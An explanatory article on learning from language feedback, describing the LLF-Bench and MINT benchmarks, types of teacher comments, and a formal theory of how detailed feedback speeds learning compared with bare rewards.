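# Learning from language feedback: whether language models change their behaviour when told what they did wrong

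## What it means to learn from language feedback

Learning from language feedback (LLF) is a machine learning setting in which an agent acts, receives comments on its actions in ordinary language, and has to improve using only those comments. In current research the agent is usually a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. The comments may come from a person, an ordinary computer program or a second model. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) named the setting and introduced a collection of tasks for testing agents in it.

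### The loop and its three parties

Cheng and colleagues describe three parties. The agent chooses actions. The world is whatever those actions affect, such as a database of films, a robot arm or a simulated house. The teacher sets the task and comments on how the agent is doing. One program often serves as both the world and the teacher.

An episode begins with an instruction, which gives the goal and the permitted actions and sometimes adds background or examples. The agent receives a first observation and acts. It then receives a new observation and a comment from a teacher, and uses both to choose its next action. For example, the instruction might be to find a treasure in a building of connected rooms by moving north, south, east or west. Each observation lists the objects and doors in the current room. After a wrong turn, the teacher might say that the last door led away from the treasure,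 or that the agent should avoid the north door next.

Researchers grade the agent with a reward, a number that scores each action, but never show it to the agent. The comments therefore have to contain information related to the reward. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which describes the setting mathematically, points out that learning is otherwise impossible. Useful comments usually come from a teacher with privileged information, meaning something the agent does not know, such as the correct answer or the route to the treasure.

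### Reinforcement learning, imitation and instruction following

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by making actions that brought higher reward more likely. The agent learns only how well it did. Xu and colleagues give the example of a critique of a summary: "the summary is mostly accurate, but it overlooks the main character's motivation." A score of 0.7 for the same summary would leave the writer to guess what was missing. Cheng and colleagues add that, because the score arrives only after the action, an RL agent has to work out what the task is and how to do it at the same time, both by trial and error.

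In imitation learning, the teacher shows the right action and the agent copies it. A demonstration conveys far more information than a score, but the teacher must be able to perform the task in the agent's place. Demonstrating a task on a robot arm can require extra equipment for steering the arm remotely, while an ordinary user can tell the arm aloud to move further left.

Instruction following also uses language, but the agent receives it before acting and doesn't have to learn from what happens next. Cheng and colleagues found that many existing tests of language-model agents were similar, because the tasks amounted to planning or looking things up, and few required an agent to learn beyond what the model could already do.

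Reinforcement learning is a special case of learning from language feedback. If the instruction is "Maximize the accumulated rewards" and every comment takes the form "You've received a reward of X", the agent has the same information as a reinforcement learning agent. If the comments name the correct action instead, they give the agent much of the information a demonstration would.

A designer can sometimes do the reverse and turn an LLF task into an RL task. If the instruction is detailed enough for a language model to tell from its observations whether it has succeeded, the designer could ignore the comments and reward success with 1 and failure with 0. Cheng and colleagues accept that this would work, but they expect it to be slow because it discards everything in the comments except whether the model succeeded. Only experiments can show how much an actual model gains from the discarded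 information.

### Earlier work on feedback in words

Education researchers had studied comments of this kind for decades. In *Focus on Formative Feedback*, Shute (2008) reviewed more than a hundred publications on formative feedback, which she defines as information given to learners that aims to change their thinking or behaviour to improve learning. She distinguishes verification, a judgment that an answer is right or wrong, from elaboration, which covers explanations, hints, worked examples and anything else that guides the learner towards a better answer. A reward provides roughly what verification does, and language can add elaboration.

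Several of the studies that Shute cites found that learners gained more from details on how to improve than from being told only whether they were right or wrong. But in two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, about a third of the studies found that feedback made learning worse. Longer comments did not reliably help either. In a 1985 experiment, college students read a 2,400-word passage and answered 16 questions on it. Those who then saw only the correct answers did better than those who also got an explanation of their mistake and were directed to the relevant lines. More detailed feedback may therefore not always teach more, whether the learner is a person or a language model.

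Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, brought free comments into machine learning with a game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes whose values only the other player, the teacher, could see. The teacher then sent chat messages in any wording, and the pair went on to the next of ten levels. From the messages of 104 pairs, and from earlier research on teaching, Sumers and colleagues distinguished three forms of comment, which they illustrate with a household robot:

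- Evaluative comments judge what the learner did ("Good job").
- Imperative comments name what the learner should have done ("You should have gone to the living room").
- Descriptive comments explain what the teacher cares about ("I don't like seeing you in the kitchen").

Each form corresponds to a signal that most earlier learning programs handled separately. Evaluative comments work like rewards, imperative ones work like demonstrations, and descriptive ones supply explanations. The human teachers mixed them freely. Evaluative comments appeared in 63 percent of episodes, descriptive ones in 34 percent and imperative ones in 6 percent, probably because describing a valuable shape was easier in this game than dictating a route. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to simple praise or criticism as the learner improved.

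Sumers and colleagues then tested programs as learners. The best program averaged 42.8 percent of the maximum score with live human teachers, close to the 44.3 percent of human learners, who had the small advantage of seeing their score. But it depended on hand-made parts. A ready-made tool rated each phrase as positive or negative, a list of synonyms linked words like "magenta" and "violet" to the colours on the screen, and further patterns identified mentions of the four corners. Another game would have needed new lists. A small neural network that learned from recorded games didn't need these parts, but it reached only 35.0 percent with live teachers and made mistakes on rarer phrasings, notably descriptions of what to avoid.

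This dependence on hand-written vocabulary helps explain why LLF drew little attention for so long. Earlier systems that learned from language could use rewards or correct actions to work out what the words meant. An LLF agent has neither, so unless it can already process ordinary language, it has to learn both the language and the task from the same comments. Cheng and colleagues regard this difficulty as the main reason LLF was neglected, and say that large language models removed it.

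### Two ways for a language model to change

A language model's output depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training. The prompt is the text the model receives as input, which in a chat normally includes the conversation so far. Feedback can change the model's behaviour through either the weights or the prompt.

In-context updating is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, demonstrated it on a large scale with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in the prompt, and the model then completed a new case. GPT-3 could also use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. Brown and colleagues left open whether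 the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the second view and describes the process as activating knowledge the model already has. If this view is right, a comment in the prompt can activate an ability the model already has but may not be able to give it a new one.

Weight-based updating changes the model itself through further training, so the change persists in every later conversation. Brown and colleagues say such training usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. A person or program must also turn each comment into a training example first, for instance by producing the improved answer it asks for. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the obstacles for organisations: the computing infrastructure, the risk that new training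 erases old abilities, and the need for new evaluation and safety checks with each update. Most deployed models therefore keep the same weights between releases.

Information can affect a model differently depending on whether it appears in the prompt or in the training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash short statements about fictional celebrities, each with the name before the description. The model then had to supply the name when given the description. It was almost always right when the statements were in the prompt, and almost always wrong when it had been trained on them instead. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers had a model write out what the statements implied and added those inferences to the training data, so the failure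 came from how the training data presented the facts. Even so, a correction that works in the prompt may not work the same way after training.

Developers also carry information from one conversation to the next without changing the model's weights, by having a program save notes and insert the relevant ones into later prompts. ChatGPT's memory works this way. According to OpenAI, it may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. Its first version saved little without a strong cue from the user, and OpenAI writes that using it could feel like talking to someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten the rest. Tablan and colleagues, whose employer makes a memory system of this type, have an agent write down a rule after each task and search its rules during the next. Technically this is all still in-context updating, since the model behaves differently only when the right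 note reaches the prompt.

### Repair, carry-over and lasting change

When the user complains that a summary of a novel leaves out the main character's motivation, the question of whether the model learned from this could mean three things.

The first is repair, in which the model corrects the same answer that was criticised. It rewrites the summary to include the missing motivation. Repair can be fairly easy, because the comment has already named what is missing and the model only has to add it. In such a case, repair is hard to distinguish from following a new instruction.

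Carry-over means applying a correction to a later, different task while the comment is still in the prompt. For example, the user might paste in a second novel and ask for a summary without mentioning motivation again. To succeed, the model has to apply a remark about one text to others, but the remark does not specify which ones. It plausibly covers novels and plays but makes no sense for a quarterly sales report. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an ordinary message can combine a factual correction, a wish for an analogy from the kitchen and an unrelated request for a poem. Any valid answer to the original question must satisfy the correction. The analogy is a matter of taste that may suit some occasions, and the poem has no bearing on the original question.

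Lasting change means that the correction still holds after the conversation ends. For example, the user might open a new chat the next week and ask for a summary of a third novel. If the comment was neither saved in a note nor used to update the weights, it cannot affect the new summary, however well the model handled the first two novels. Li and colleagues also observe that without some persistent update, a comment affects only the dialogue in which it was made. A note can apply to a single user, while a change to shared weights affects everyone who uses the model.

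Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in the next, and research on human learners gives some reason to expect this. Shute describes a 1994 experiment with verbal analogy problems in which students who received the correct answers did clearly better on a retention test than students who received general advice, but the two groups did not differ significantly on a test of transfer to new problems. In a 1989 experiment on a simple timing task, people who heard their results only after every 15 attempts performed worse during practice than people who heard them each time, but made fewer errors on a delayed test. In both experiments, which kind of feedback looked better depended on the measure the researchers chose, though the parallel with language models is loose because people do not have separate prompts and weights.

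The same feedback can help a coding model fix its current work and later change how it handles new tasks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), describes a coding agent that tries to fix a reported bug. The agent writes a patch, runs the project's tests, and uses the error messages as feedback to revise the patch until the tests pass. Its weights don't change during this process. Later, developers collect the successful and failed attempts and train the model to prefer the successful ones. The error messages affect how it handles the next bug in a new session only after this training.

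## What LLF-Bench tests and how it is built

Cheng and colleagues released LLF-Bench in December 2023. It implements the loop of agent, world and teacher in software. The teacher is an ordinary program that evaluates each action and puts the result into ready-made sentences, so no person or language model has to write comments during a test.

In every LLF-Bench task, a person could tell from the instruction and observations when the task is finished, but could not work out the best actions in advance. Some information is always hidden, such as the layout of a building or the payouts of a slot machine, and the agent has to discover it by acting and using the language feedback.

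### The eight problem sets

The table follows Cheng and colleagues' summary of their tasks. The horizon is the maximum number of actions in one episode. The letters in the last column stand for types of comment: r is a score in words, hp and hn explain a good or bad past action, and fp and fn suggest what to do or avoid next.

| Problem set | What the agent has to learn | Action space | Horizon | Feedback supported |
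|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Which of several options pays best | A choice from a list | 1 | All five types |
| Poem | How to meet limits on lines and syllables | Free text | 1 | All five types |
| Movie recommendation | Which titles fit a user's preferences | Free text | 1 | All five types |
| Optimization | Which inputs give an unknown function its lowest value | Continuous numbers | 10 | All five types |
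| Parking | How throttle and steering move a car | Continuous numbers | 100 | r, hp, hn |
| Gridworld | The way through connected rooms to a treasure | Up to four directions | 20 | All five types |
| ALFWorld | How to carry out household tasks | Free text | 100 | All five types |
| Meta-World | Where to move a robot arm to handle an object | Continuous numbers | 30 | r, hp, hn, fp |

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the available plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. LLF-Bench includes eight versions of this problem. Each play is complete in itself, so the horizon is 1, but the agent plays many rounds. Researchers grade the agent by its regret, the total reward it lost by not choosing the best machine from the start.

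In the poem tasks, the model must write in a fixed form such as the haiku, which has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, or the tanka, which has five lines of 5, 7, 5, 7 and 7. The program counts syllables with Carnegie Mellon University's pronouncing dictionary and comments on each line. In *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024) describe the original version of this task, in which the reward is the fraction of lines that meet the requirement. They chose it because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had difficulty writing such poems, while a program can check them easily.

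In the movie recommendation task, the program invents a user who wants, for example, a family-friendly comedy from the 1980s. The agent can recommend any number of titles. The program looks up each title in a film database and points out which preferences it violates.

The optimization tasks use eight mathematical functions. The agent proposes input values, sees the output, and tries to make it as small as possible. The program calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which the output rises or falls, compares it with the agent's latest change, and writes a comment describing the result. Nie and colleagues, who also tested this task, noticed that models were quick to guess that the lowest point is where every input is zero, so they used only functions whose lowest point is elsewhere. LLF-Bench includes the Bohachevsky function, which in its standard form is lowest where every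 input is zero. Unless the program shifts the function, a model could succeed with a lucky first guess.

In the parking tasks, the agent controls the throttle and steering of a simulated car and must reach a given space without hitting anything. The comments describe its progress and any collisions but offer no suggestions, probably because the program has access to the distance to the space but not to the best steering movement.

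Gridworld is the treasure hunt from the earlier example. Each room has at most four doors, and a door always leads to the same place. If the agent picks a direction without a door, it stays where it is. Researchers can change the number of rooms, the number of objects, and the distance to the treasure.

LLF-Bench adapts ALFWorld, a text game that simulates a house. The agent receives a household task, a description of its surroundings and a list of valid actions, and responds with a command such as "open drawer 1". The task and house can change between episodes, so remembering where things were last time may not help. LLF-Bench generates its feedback using an ideal sequence of actions for that episode.

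Meta-World, also an existing benchmark, contains 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button or pushing a puck to a target. In the original, the agent applies force in small increments, but Cheng and colleagues changed this for LLF-Bench so that the agent names a target position and a built-in controller moves the arm there. This shortens the task and is closer to how industry uses such robots, but it means scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

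### Five types of comment

Cheng and colleagues took three functions of feedback from Shute's review: judging current performance, explaining past behaviour and suggesting future behaviour. They divided explanations and suggestions into positive and negative ones, which gives five basic types.

A haiku can illustrate all five. Suppose the agent writes "Rain on the tin roof / the old dog sleeps beside the door / no one comes to call". The middle line has eight syllables, one too many. The comments in this table are invented examples, not quotations from LLF-Bench.

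| Type | What it contains | Illustrative comment on the haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (r) | The score, put into words | "Your poem scored 0.67." |
| Hindsight positive (hp) | Why a past action was good | "Lines 1 and 3 are right because they have five syllables each." |
| Hindsight negative (hn) | Why a past action was bad | "Line 2 is wrong because it has eight syllables." |
| Future positive (fp) | A good action to take next | "Next time, make line 2 one syllable shorter." |
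| Future negative (fn) | An action to avoid next | "Next time, don't write eight syllables in line 2." |

These comments leave the agent with different amounts to work out. From a score of 0.67, it can infer that one line in three failed, but it has to count syllables to find out which. Praise for lines 1 and 3 lets it identify the faulty line by elimination, but not what is wrong with it. The criticism of line 2 gives the line and its syllable count, so the agent only has to compare that count with the seven syllables the instruction asked for. The suggestion to shorten the line leaves almost nothing to infer, and the agent can fix the line by replacing "beside" with "by". The warning against eight syllables rules out one mistake, but an agent could obey it and write nine.

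Researchers can select one or more of these types. By default, LLF-Bench gives every type that the task supports, so the agent would receive all five comments on its haiku. In the mixed setting, the program picks a random subset after each action. The agent might see the score and a warning after its first poem and only an explanation after its second. Cheng and colleagues consider such combinations more realistic than repeating one type of comment throughout. Another setting gives no comments and is meant for debugging.

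*Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reduces the scheme to hindsight ("You are getting too close to the enemy") and foresight ("You should go right to get closer to the target"). Cheng and colleagues match their types to the three forms that Sumers and colleagues found in human chat messages: evaluative comments to r, descriptive ones to hp and hn, and imperative ones to fp and fn. The match is loose because an imperative comment can be about a past action, whereas fp and fn are about the next one.

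Nie and colleagues instead ask whether a comment gives a direction for change. "This coffee is too hot for me" does, because the next cup should be cooler. A complaint that the temperature is not quite right leaves open whether to heat or cool the coffee. Both would count as hindsight negative in LLF-Bench. "Line 2 has the wrong number of syllables" and "line 2 has eight syllables" also belong to one type but differ in how much they help. Because comments of the same type can contain different amounts of information, researchers need to take care when comparing results for one type across problem sets. Xu and colleagues later proved for an idealised problem that the type of feedback can make learning much easier or harder.

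### Three types of instruction

LLF-Bench also varies what the agent knows at the start. A basic instruction gives the goal, the meaning of the available actions and the answer format, which is enough for a literate person to begin. A complete instruction adds the information needed to work out the best way to act. In gridworld, this could in principle include a map. A practical instruction is the basic one plus the comments on the agent's earlier actions.

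Cheng and colleagues define the goal of learning as getting an agent with the practical instruction to perform as well as it would with the complete one, as quickly as possible. Its performance with the complete instruction shows what it can do when it has nothing left to discover. If the agent finds the treasure with a map but not with comments, it probably has trouble learning from comments. If it fails even with a map, it has a different problem, perhaps with planning a route.

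Only the bandit and gridworld tasks support all three instruction types. The other six have just the basic instruction, so failures on them are harder to interpret. An agent that cannot finish a household task in ALFWorld may have ignored the feedback, or it may have been unable to do the task however well someone explained it.

### Guards against memorised prompts

A developer can often raise a language model's score by tailoring the prompt to one test. Many language-model agents depend on prompts written for a single task, and Cheng and colleagues worried that such an agent would appear to have learned when its developer had already supplied the solution. They call this prompt hacking and use three measures to counter it.

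First, LLF-Bench supplies the task instruction as part of the simulated environment, whereas in many earlier tests developers could choose how to describe the situation to the model. The developer has to build an agent that accepts whatever instruction it is given, preferably across all eight problem sets.

The second measure is paraphrasing. For each task, Cheng and colleagues prepared about 4 to 20 wordings of every instruction and every type of comment, some with help from ChatGPT and GPT-4. When randomisation is on, the program picks one wording each time. Earlier research found that language models can give very different answers to prompts with the same meaning, so an agent that can handle only one phrasing should do worse here. Researchers can also fix the wording, or set a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable.

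The third measure is to change the task between episodes. In the bandit tasks, the program reorders the options and, in some versions, changes the payouts. In gridworld, it can change which rooms connect to which. Memorising "choose the third option" or "go north twice" therefore doesn't help an agent in the next episode.

Reshuffling is a stronger protection than paraphrasing. The templates have been public since 2023, so a newer model may well have been trained on them, in which case the paraphrases would be familiar. But memorizing every template would not reveal where the treasure is after a reshuffle. Reshuffling helps less in the poem tasks, since a haiku always has the same syllable pattern.

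### The interface and the hidden reward

LLF-Bench uses the conventions of Gym, a programming interface that OpenAI published in 2016 and that became common in reinforcement learning. A researcher needs three commands. "Make" creates a task with the chosen types of instruction and feedback. "Reset" starts an episode and returns the instruction and first observation. "Step" sends an action to the simulated world and returns the consequences.

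After each step, the researcher's program gives the agent the new observation and the comment, and the agent chooses another action. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of moves. For tasks that involve numbers, such as parking, LLF-Bench can translate observations and actions into text, so a language model can attempt every problem set.

Each step command also returns the numeric reward, which researchers need to grade the agent automatically. Returning it keeps the tasks usable for ordinary reinforcement learning programs, which need a reward after every action. The researcher's program is supposed to record the reward and pass only the text to the agent. Cheng and colleagues state in bold in the documentation of their public code that the reward should not reach the learning agent, but the software does not enforce this.

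In the default setting, the agent never receives the reward as a separate number but may still read it in a comment. Comments of type r contain the score or a statement of success, and the default includes them wherever a task supports them. Researchers who want to know what an agent can learn from explanations or suggestions alone have to switch type r off.

### MINT and comments written by a model

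*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark released a few months before LLF-Bench, also includes feedback in words, but GPT-4 writes it. Its creators started with 29,307 problems from eight existing datasets for reasoning, programming and household tasks. They removed problems that GPT-3.5 could finish within two turns and others that needed little interaction, then sampled 586 from the rest. Of these, 134 come from ALFWorld, which LLF-Bench also uses.

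The model under test has five turns. In each turn it can run Python code or propose a solution, with at most two proposals in total. In the control condition, the only reply to a wrong proposal is "Your answer is wrong." In the feedback condition, GPT-4 also comments after each turn. The difference in success rate between the two conditions measures how much the comments help.

Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to act as a teacher and guide the model without giving away the solution. By default, GPT-4 did not have the correct solution either, whereas LLF-Bench's teacher computes its comments from privileged information such as the true gradient or the ideal sequence of actions.

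In one of the published conversations, GPT-4 acted as the teacher while GPT-3.5 tried to find the product of the three roots of x³ − 3x − 5 = 0, which is 5. GPT-3.5 used the right formula but put in 5 where it needed −5, and got −5. GPT-4 called this good and advised submitting it. When the answer turned out to be wrong, GPT-4 wrongly attributed the error to the formula and offered another, which is equivalent for an equation of this kind. But it also wrote out the new formula with the correct numbers and sign, which was nearly the whole answer, and GPT-3.5 succeeded by copying them. A program that calculates its comments from the correct answer would not have praised the −5.

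Giving GPT-4 the correct solution helped on some tasks but not on others. With GPT-3.5 as the student, ordinary comments raised the success rate in programming by 9.6 percentage points over no comments, and comments based on the solution raised it by 18.4 points. On the household tasks, ordinary comments raised it by 24.6 points, but comments based on the solution lowered it by 9 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 became confused when the student's first actions departed from the correct sequence. LLF-Bench's comments in ALFWorld also rely on an ideal sequence, so they could be unsuitable for an agent that has taken another route unless the program adjusts the sequence as the agent acts.

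MINT scores also depend on which model gives the feedback. GPT-4's comments raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 15.2 points, but comments from another version of GPT-3.5 lowered it by 10.4. If OpenAI withdraws the version of GPT-4 that Wang and colleagues used, nobody can repeat the test exactly. Cheng and colleagues object to model-written feedback because it costs money, makes results more variable and may not capture the range of ways people give feedback.

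The last objection applies at least as strongly to LLF-Bench, whose teacher has only 4 to 20 templates for each type of comment. For MINT, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments with human ones on 113 conversations. Judges found GPT-4's comments at least as helpful in 91 percent of cases, and usually could not tell which looked more human. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either, solving 33.6 percent of the tasks after a comment from GPT-4 and 32.7 percent after a human one. Testing a model on MINT cost around 100 dollars in 2023, about 7 percent of what human teachers would have cost. LLF-Bench's templates cost almost nothing to run, but there is no comparable evidence that models respond to them as they would to a person.

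### What a score would show

Cheng and colleagues introduced LLF-Bench in a paper that they also presented at a workshop on language-model agents. The paper contains no scores for any agent. They argue that the benchmark is needed and describe how it works, but they do not show how hard the tasks are or whether better learners score higher on them.

Cheng and colleagues added scores later, in a 2024 update to the public code repository. They list results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and other language models under two conditions. In the "skyline" condition, the agents received every type of comment. These results show roughly the best performance to expect, because all the comments together usually contain everything needed for a nearly perfect solution. In the "baseline" condition, the agents received only scores and explanations of past actions. Every agent simply kept its earlier observations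 and comments in the prompt, so any improvement came from in-context updating.

The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 come from only 10 episodes per problem set, except for ALFWorld, where they had 50. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 10 episodes has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a 20-point gap between two such agents could easily be chance. With 50 episodes, the number used for the other models, the standard error falls to about 7 points.

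Maintenance also seems to have slowed. As of autumn 2025, the code had not changed since March. The installation guide specifies Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2024, but ALFWorld requires Python 3.9. So someone who follows the guide needs two separate installations to test an agent on all eight problem sets.

A high score with every comment switched on is weak evidence of learning, because a suggestion can name the next good action. If the teacher in gridworld says after every move which door to take next, the agent can reach the treasure by following these directions, without remembering any of the rooms. Xu and colleagues observe that when a comment states the best action, language models tend to trust it and act without working out how the rewards depend on their actions in general.

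Obeying suggestions is closer to following instructions than to learning from experience, though it is still useful. A user who asks for larger title text wants exactly that, and in Meta-World the agent still has to turn advice about the arm into suitable numbers. A researcher could distinguish obedience from learning by giving the agent suggestions for several episodes, then turning the comments off and keeping the same rooms. An agent that had learned the route would find the treasure without having to search for it.

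An agent given only scores or negative explanations has to infer more. A low score doesn't identify a better action, so the agent must try others and compare. "Going north was a mistake" rules out one door, so how much the agent still has to infer depends on the number of alternatives. In a room with four doors, three remain, but in a room with two, the criticism identifies the right door just as a suggestion would.

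A score also mixes what the agent learned with what it could already do. An agent can recognise success from the instruction and observations, so it may solve a task by trial and error. The model may also already be good at such tasks. Running the same tasks without comments would show how much the comments add. In a similar comparison in MINT, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 solved 2.7 percentage points more tasks when GPT-4 only labelled each step good or bad than with no comments, and 15.1 points more with full comments. LLF-Bench's settings allow the same experiment, but neither of the repository's two conditions omits comments.

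The teacher's reliability limits what a benchmark score can show about conversations with people. Template comments are mostly accurate, apart from occasional errors such as a wrong syllable count for a word with two pronunciations. The human teachers that Sumers and colleagues studied rarely named the right action, whereas LLF-Bench's default teacher gives a score, explanations and suggestions together wherever the task allows. Its comments also don't reverse earlier ones or combine a correction with an unrelated request. An agent could therefore do well without being able to judge which parts of a message matter, or whether the teacher is right.

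Most of the tasks test repair or carry-over. Rewriting the haiku after a comment on line 2 is repair, and so is replacing a rejected film. In gridworld, the agent applies a comment about one room to its choice in the next, which goes beyond repair but stays within a single task. ALFWorld comes closest to carry-over, if the agent keeps the earlier comments in its prompt when it enters a new house. None of the eight problem sets tests whether a correction lasts once the comments are no longer in the prompt. A developer could retrain the model between episodes, or have it save notes, and then test it again, but LLF-Bench does not specify a procedure for this.

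## The view that words teach faster than rewards

Many researchers expect an agent to learn in fewer attempts from comments than from scores. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that reinforcement learning typically gives a language model "a single bit of information per rollout" (one complete attempt at a task). They place text feedback between such a reward and a full worked solution, because a comment can locate an error or name a broken rule and takes less work to produce than a solution.

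Xu and colleagues formalized this intuition by proving that an agent can learn from comments without seeing any reward if certain conditions hold. They also gave examples in which comments make learning exponentially faster. Their theory is about in-context updating.

### Regret without visible rewards

In the formal setting, the agent has a finite set of actions. In round t it chooses an action Aₜ and receives a comment Oₜ. The comment is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the action, so the same action can bring different comments. The action also earns a reward r(Aₜ) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees.

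This is the multi-armed bandit problem with the payouts hidden and a teacher commenting on each play. The situation doesn't change from one round to the next, so an action that earned 0.4 once will always earn 0.4. The agent's regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σ (R_max − E[r(Aₜ)]), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1,

where R_max is the reward of the best action and E stands for the expected value. Suppose the best action earns 1. An agent that spends ten rounds on an action worth 0.4 and then switches to the best one has a regret of 6, however long it continues. An agent that never switches adds 0.6 in every round. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

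### Hypotheses and the verifier

In this theory, the agent starts with a large set of hypotheses, one of which is true, and learns by ruling out false ones. A hypothesis, written η, is a text that describes the problem in enough detail to determine the reward of every action and the probability of every comment. For a film recommender, it could describe the user's tastes, such as a liking for fantasy films made since 2000.

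To use a comment, the agent needs a way to check it against a hypothesis, which Xu and colleagues call the hypothesis verifier. The verifier takes an action a, a comment o and a hypothesis η, and returns a penalty ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, with 0 meaning that the comment is consistent with the hypothesis. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to unit tests for code, since passing means only that nothing has contradicted the hypothesis so far.

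Their example is a coin whose probability of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent guesses heads or tails, and the teacher replies "match" or "miss". For each hypothesis about the probability, the verifier returns a penalty of 1 if the reply would be impossible under that hypothesis and 0 otherwise. If the agent guesses heads and the teacher replies "match", the hypothesis of 0 gets a penalty of 1, because such a coin never lands heads, and the other two get 0.

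This verifier cannot distinguish 0.1 from 0.5 however long the game lasts, because both allow every possible reply. If the teacher added that the coin seems to favour tails, a verifier that used this comment could penalise the fair-coin hypothesis.

The theory rests on three assumptions:

- The agent can tell from any hypothesis how much reward each action would earn. In practice, a language model could judge this. The agent does not have to predict what the teacher would say, which would be much harder.
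- The agent has access to a hypothesis verifier.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis has the lowest average penalty, or ties for the lowest, whatever action the agent takes.

The last assumption can hold even if a teacher occasionally misreads a line or a verifier sometimes misjudges a comment, as long as the errors don't consistently favour a false hypothesis. It fails if a teacher always praises the same wrong step, because those comments fit a false hypothesis better than the true one.

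### The transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues adapted the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards, to measure how hard a problem is to learn from a given kind of comment. In *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), Russo and Van Roy explain that a measure for an exploring agent has to guarantee that the agent will gain useful information by exploring, not just that it could.

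The adapted version, the transfer eluder dimension, is the length of the longest possible sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain when the agent comes to try it. An action's reward is uncertain if two hypotheses fit all the comments on earlier actions but predict different rewards for this one. If the dimension is low, a few comments are enough to determine the rewards of all the actions.

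In symbols, suppose that η′ is true and generates the comments. Let D(a, η, η′) be the average penalty that η then receives for action a, minus the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis receives there. If D is small, the comments on a hardly count against η. An action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if, for every pair of hypotheses η and η′,

D(a₁, η, η′) + … + D(aₙ, η, η′) ≤ ε² implies |r(a, η) − r(a, η′)| ≤ ε.

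Otherwise a is ε-transfer independent of them. The transfer eluder dimension at precision ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each action is ε′-transfer independent of those before it. In the original eluder dimension, the sum on the left contains squared differences between past rewards, which Xu and colleagues replaced with differences in how well the hypotheses fit past comments. If the comments are random text, they give no evidence against any hypothesis, so the dimension is infinite.

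### Five hidden steps

Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mathematics problem whose solution has L steps. The agent has S options for each step and must find the one correct sequence. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise.

A combination lock with five dials and ten digits per dial has the same structure, with S = 10 and L = 5. The last column of the table, calculated separately for this lock, gives the most attempts a careful agent could need, including the one that opens it.

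| Feedback after each attempt | Order of the dimension | With S = 10, L = 5 | Most attempts for the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | S^L | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Position of the first mistake | S × L | 50 | 46 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 5 | 6 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The dimensions are orders of growth, not exact counts, which is why the last two columns differ.

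With only a bare reward, each failure eliminates one of 100,000 combinations. If the teacher instead names the first wrong dial, the agent can solve the dials one at a time, making at most nine wrong guesses per dial, or 45 in all, before it succeeds. A correction gives the right digit, so each failure fixes at least one dial and the agent needs at most six attempts, however many options each dial has. With 100 options per dial, the bare reward would leave ten billion combinations to search.

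Xu and colleagues match these four kinds of feedback to LLF-Bench's r, hn, hp and fp comments, though correcting a mistake seems closer to suggesting an action than to praising a past one.

In a second example, the agent has to guess a string of L zeros and ones, and the teacher says which digits are right. An agent given only a reward has 2^L strings to try, more than a million when L is 20. With the teacher's comments, the dimension is 1, and the agent can flip every wrong digit after one guess, even though the teacher never stated the answer.

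Both examples compare detailed comments with the least informative reward. A number can also convey the position of the first mistake. A scoring rule that gave a fifth of a point for every correct dial before the first wrong one would contain the same information as the comment, and the agent could learn just as fast. The exponential gain therefore comes from the detail in the feedback rather than from the use of words. Language still has a practical advantage, because a teacher can add a new kind of detail without designing a new scoring rule.

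More detailed feedback can also greatly speed up learning when the feedback is purely numerical. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a two-step problem in which an agent that sees only its total score needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, the number of unknown quantities in the reward rule. When the agent sees a separate score for each step, existing algorithms need a number of attempts that grows only with d².

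But learning from a bare reward isn't always so slow. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that when agents learn from a fixed collection of recorded attempts, total scores are no harder to learn from than step-by-step scores, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that the recordings cover the situations and choices that matter. Random guesses at the lock don't provide that coverage, because on average only one in 100,000 contains the full solution.

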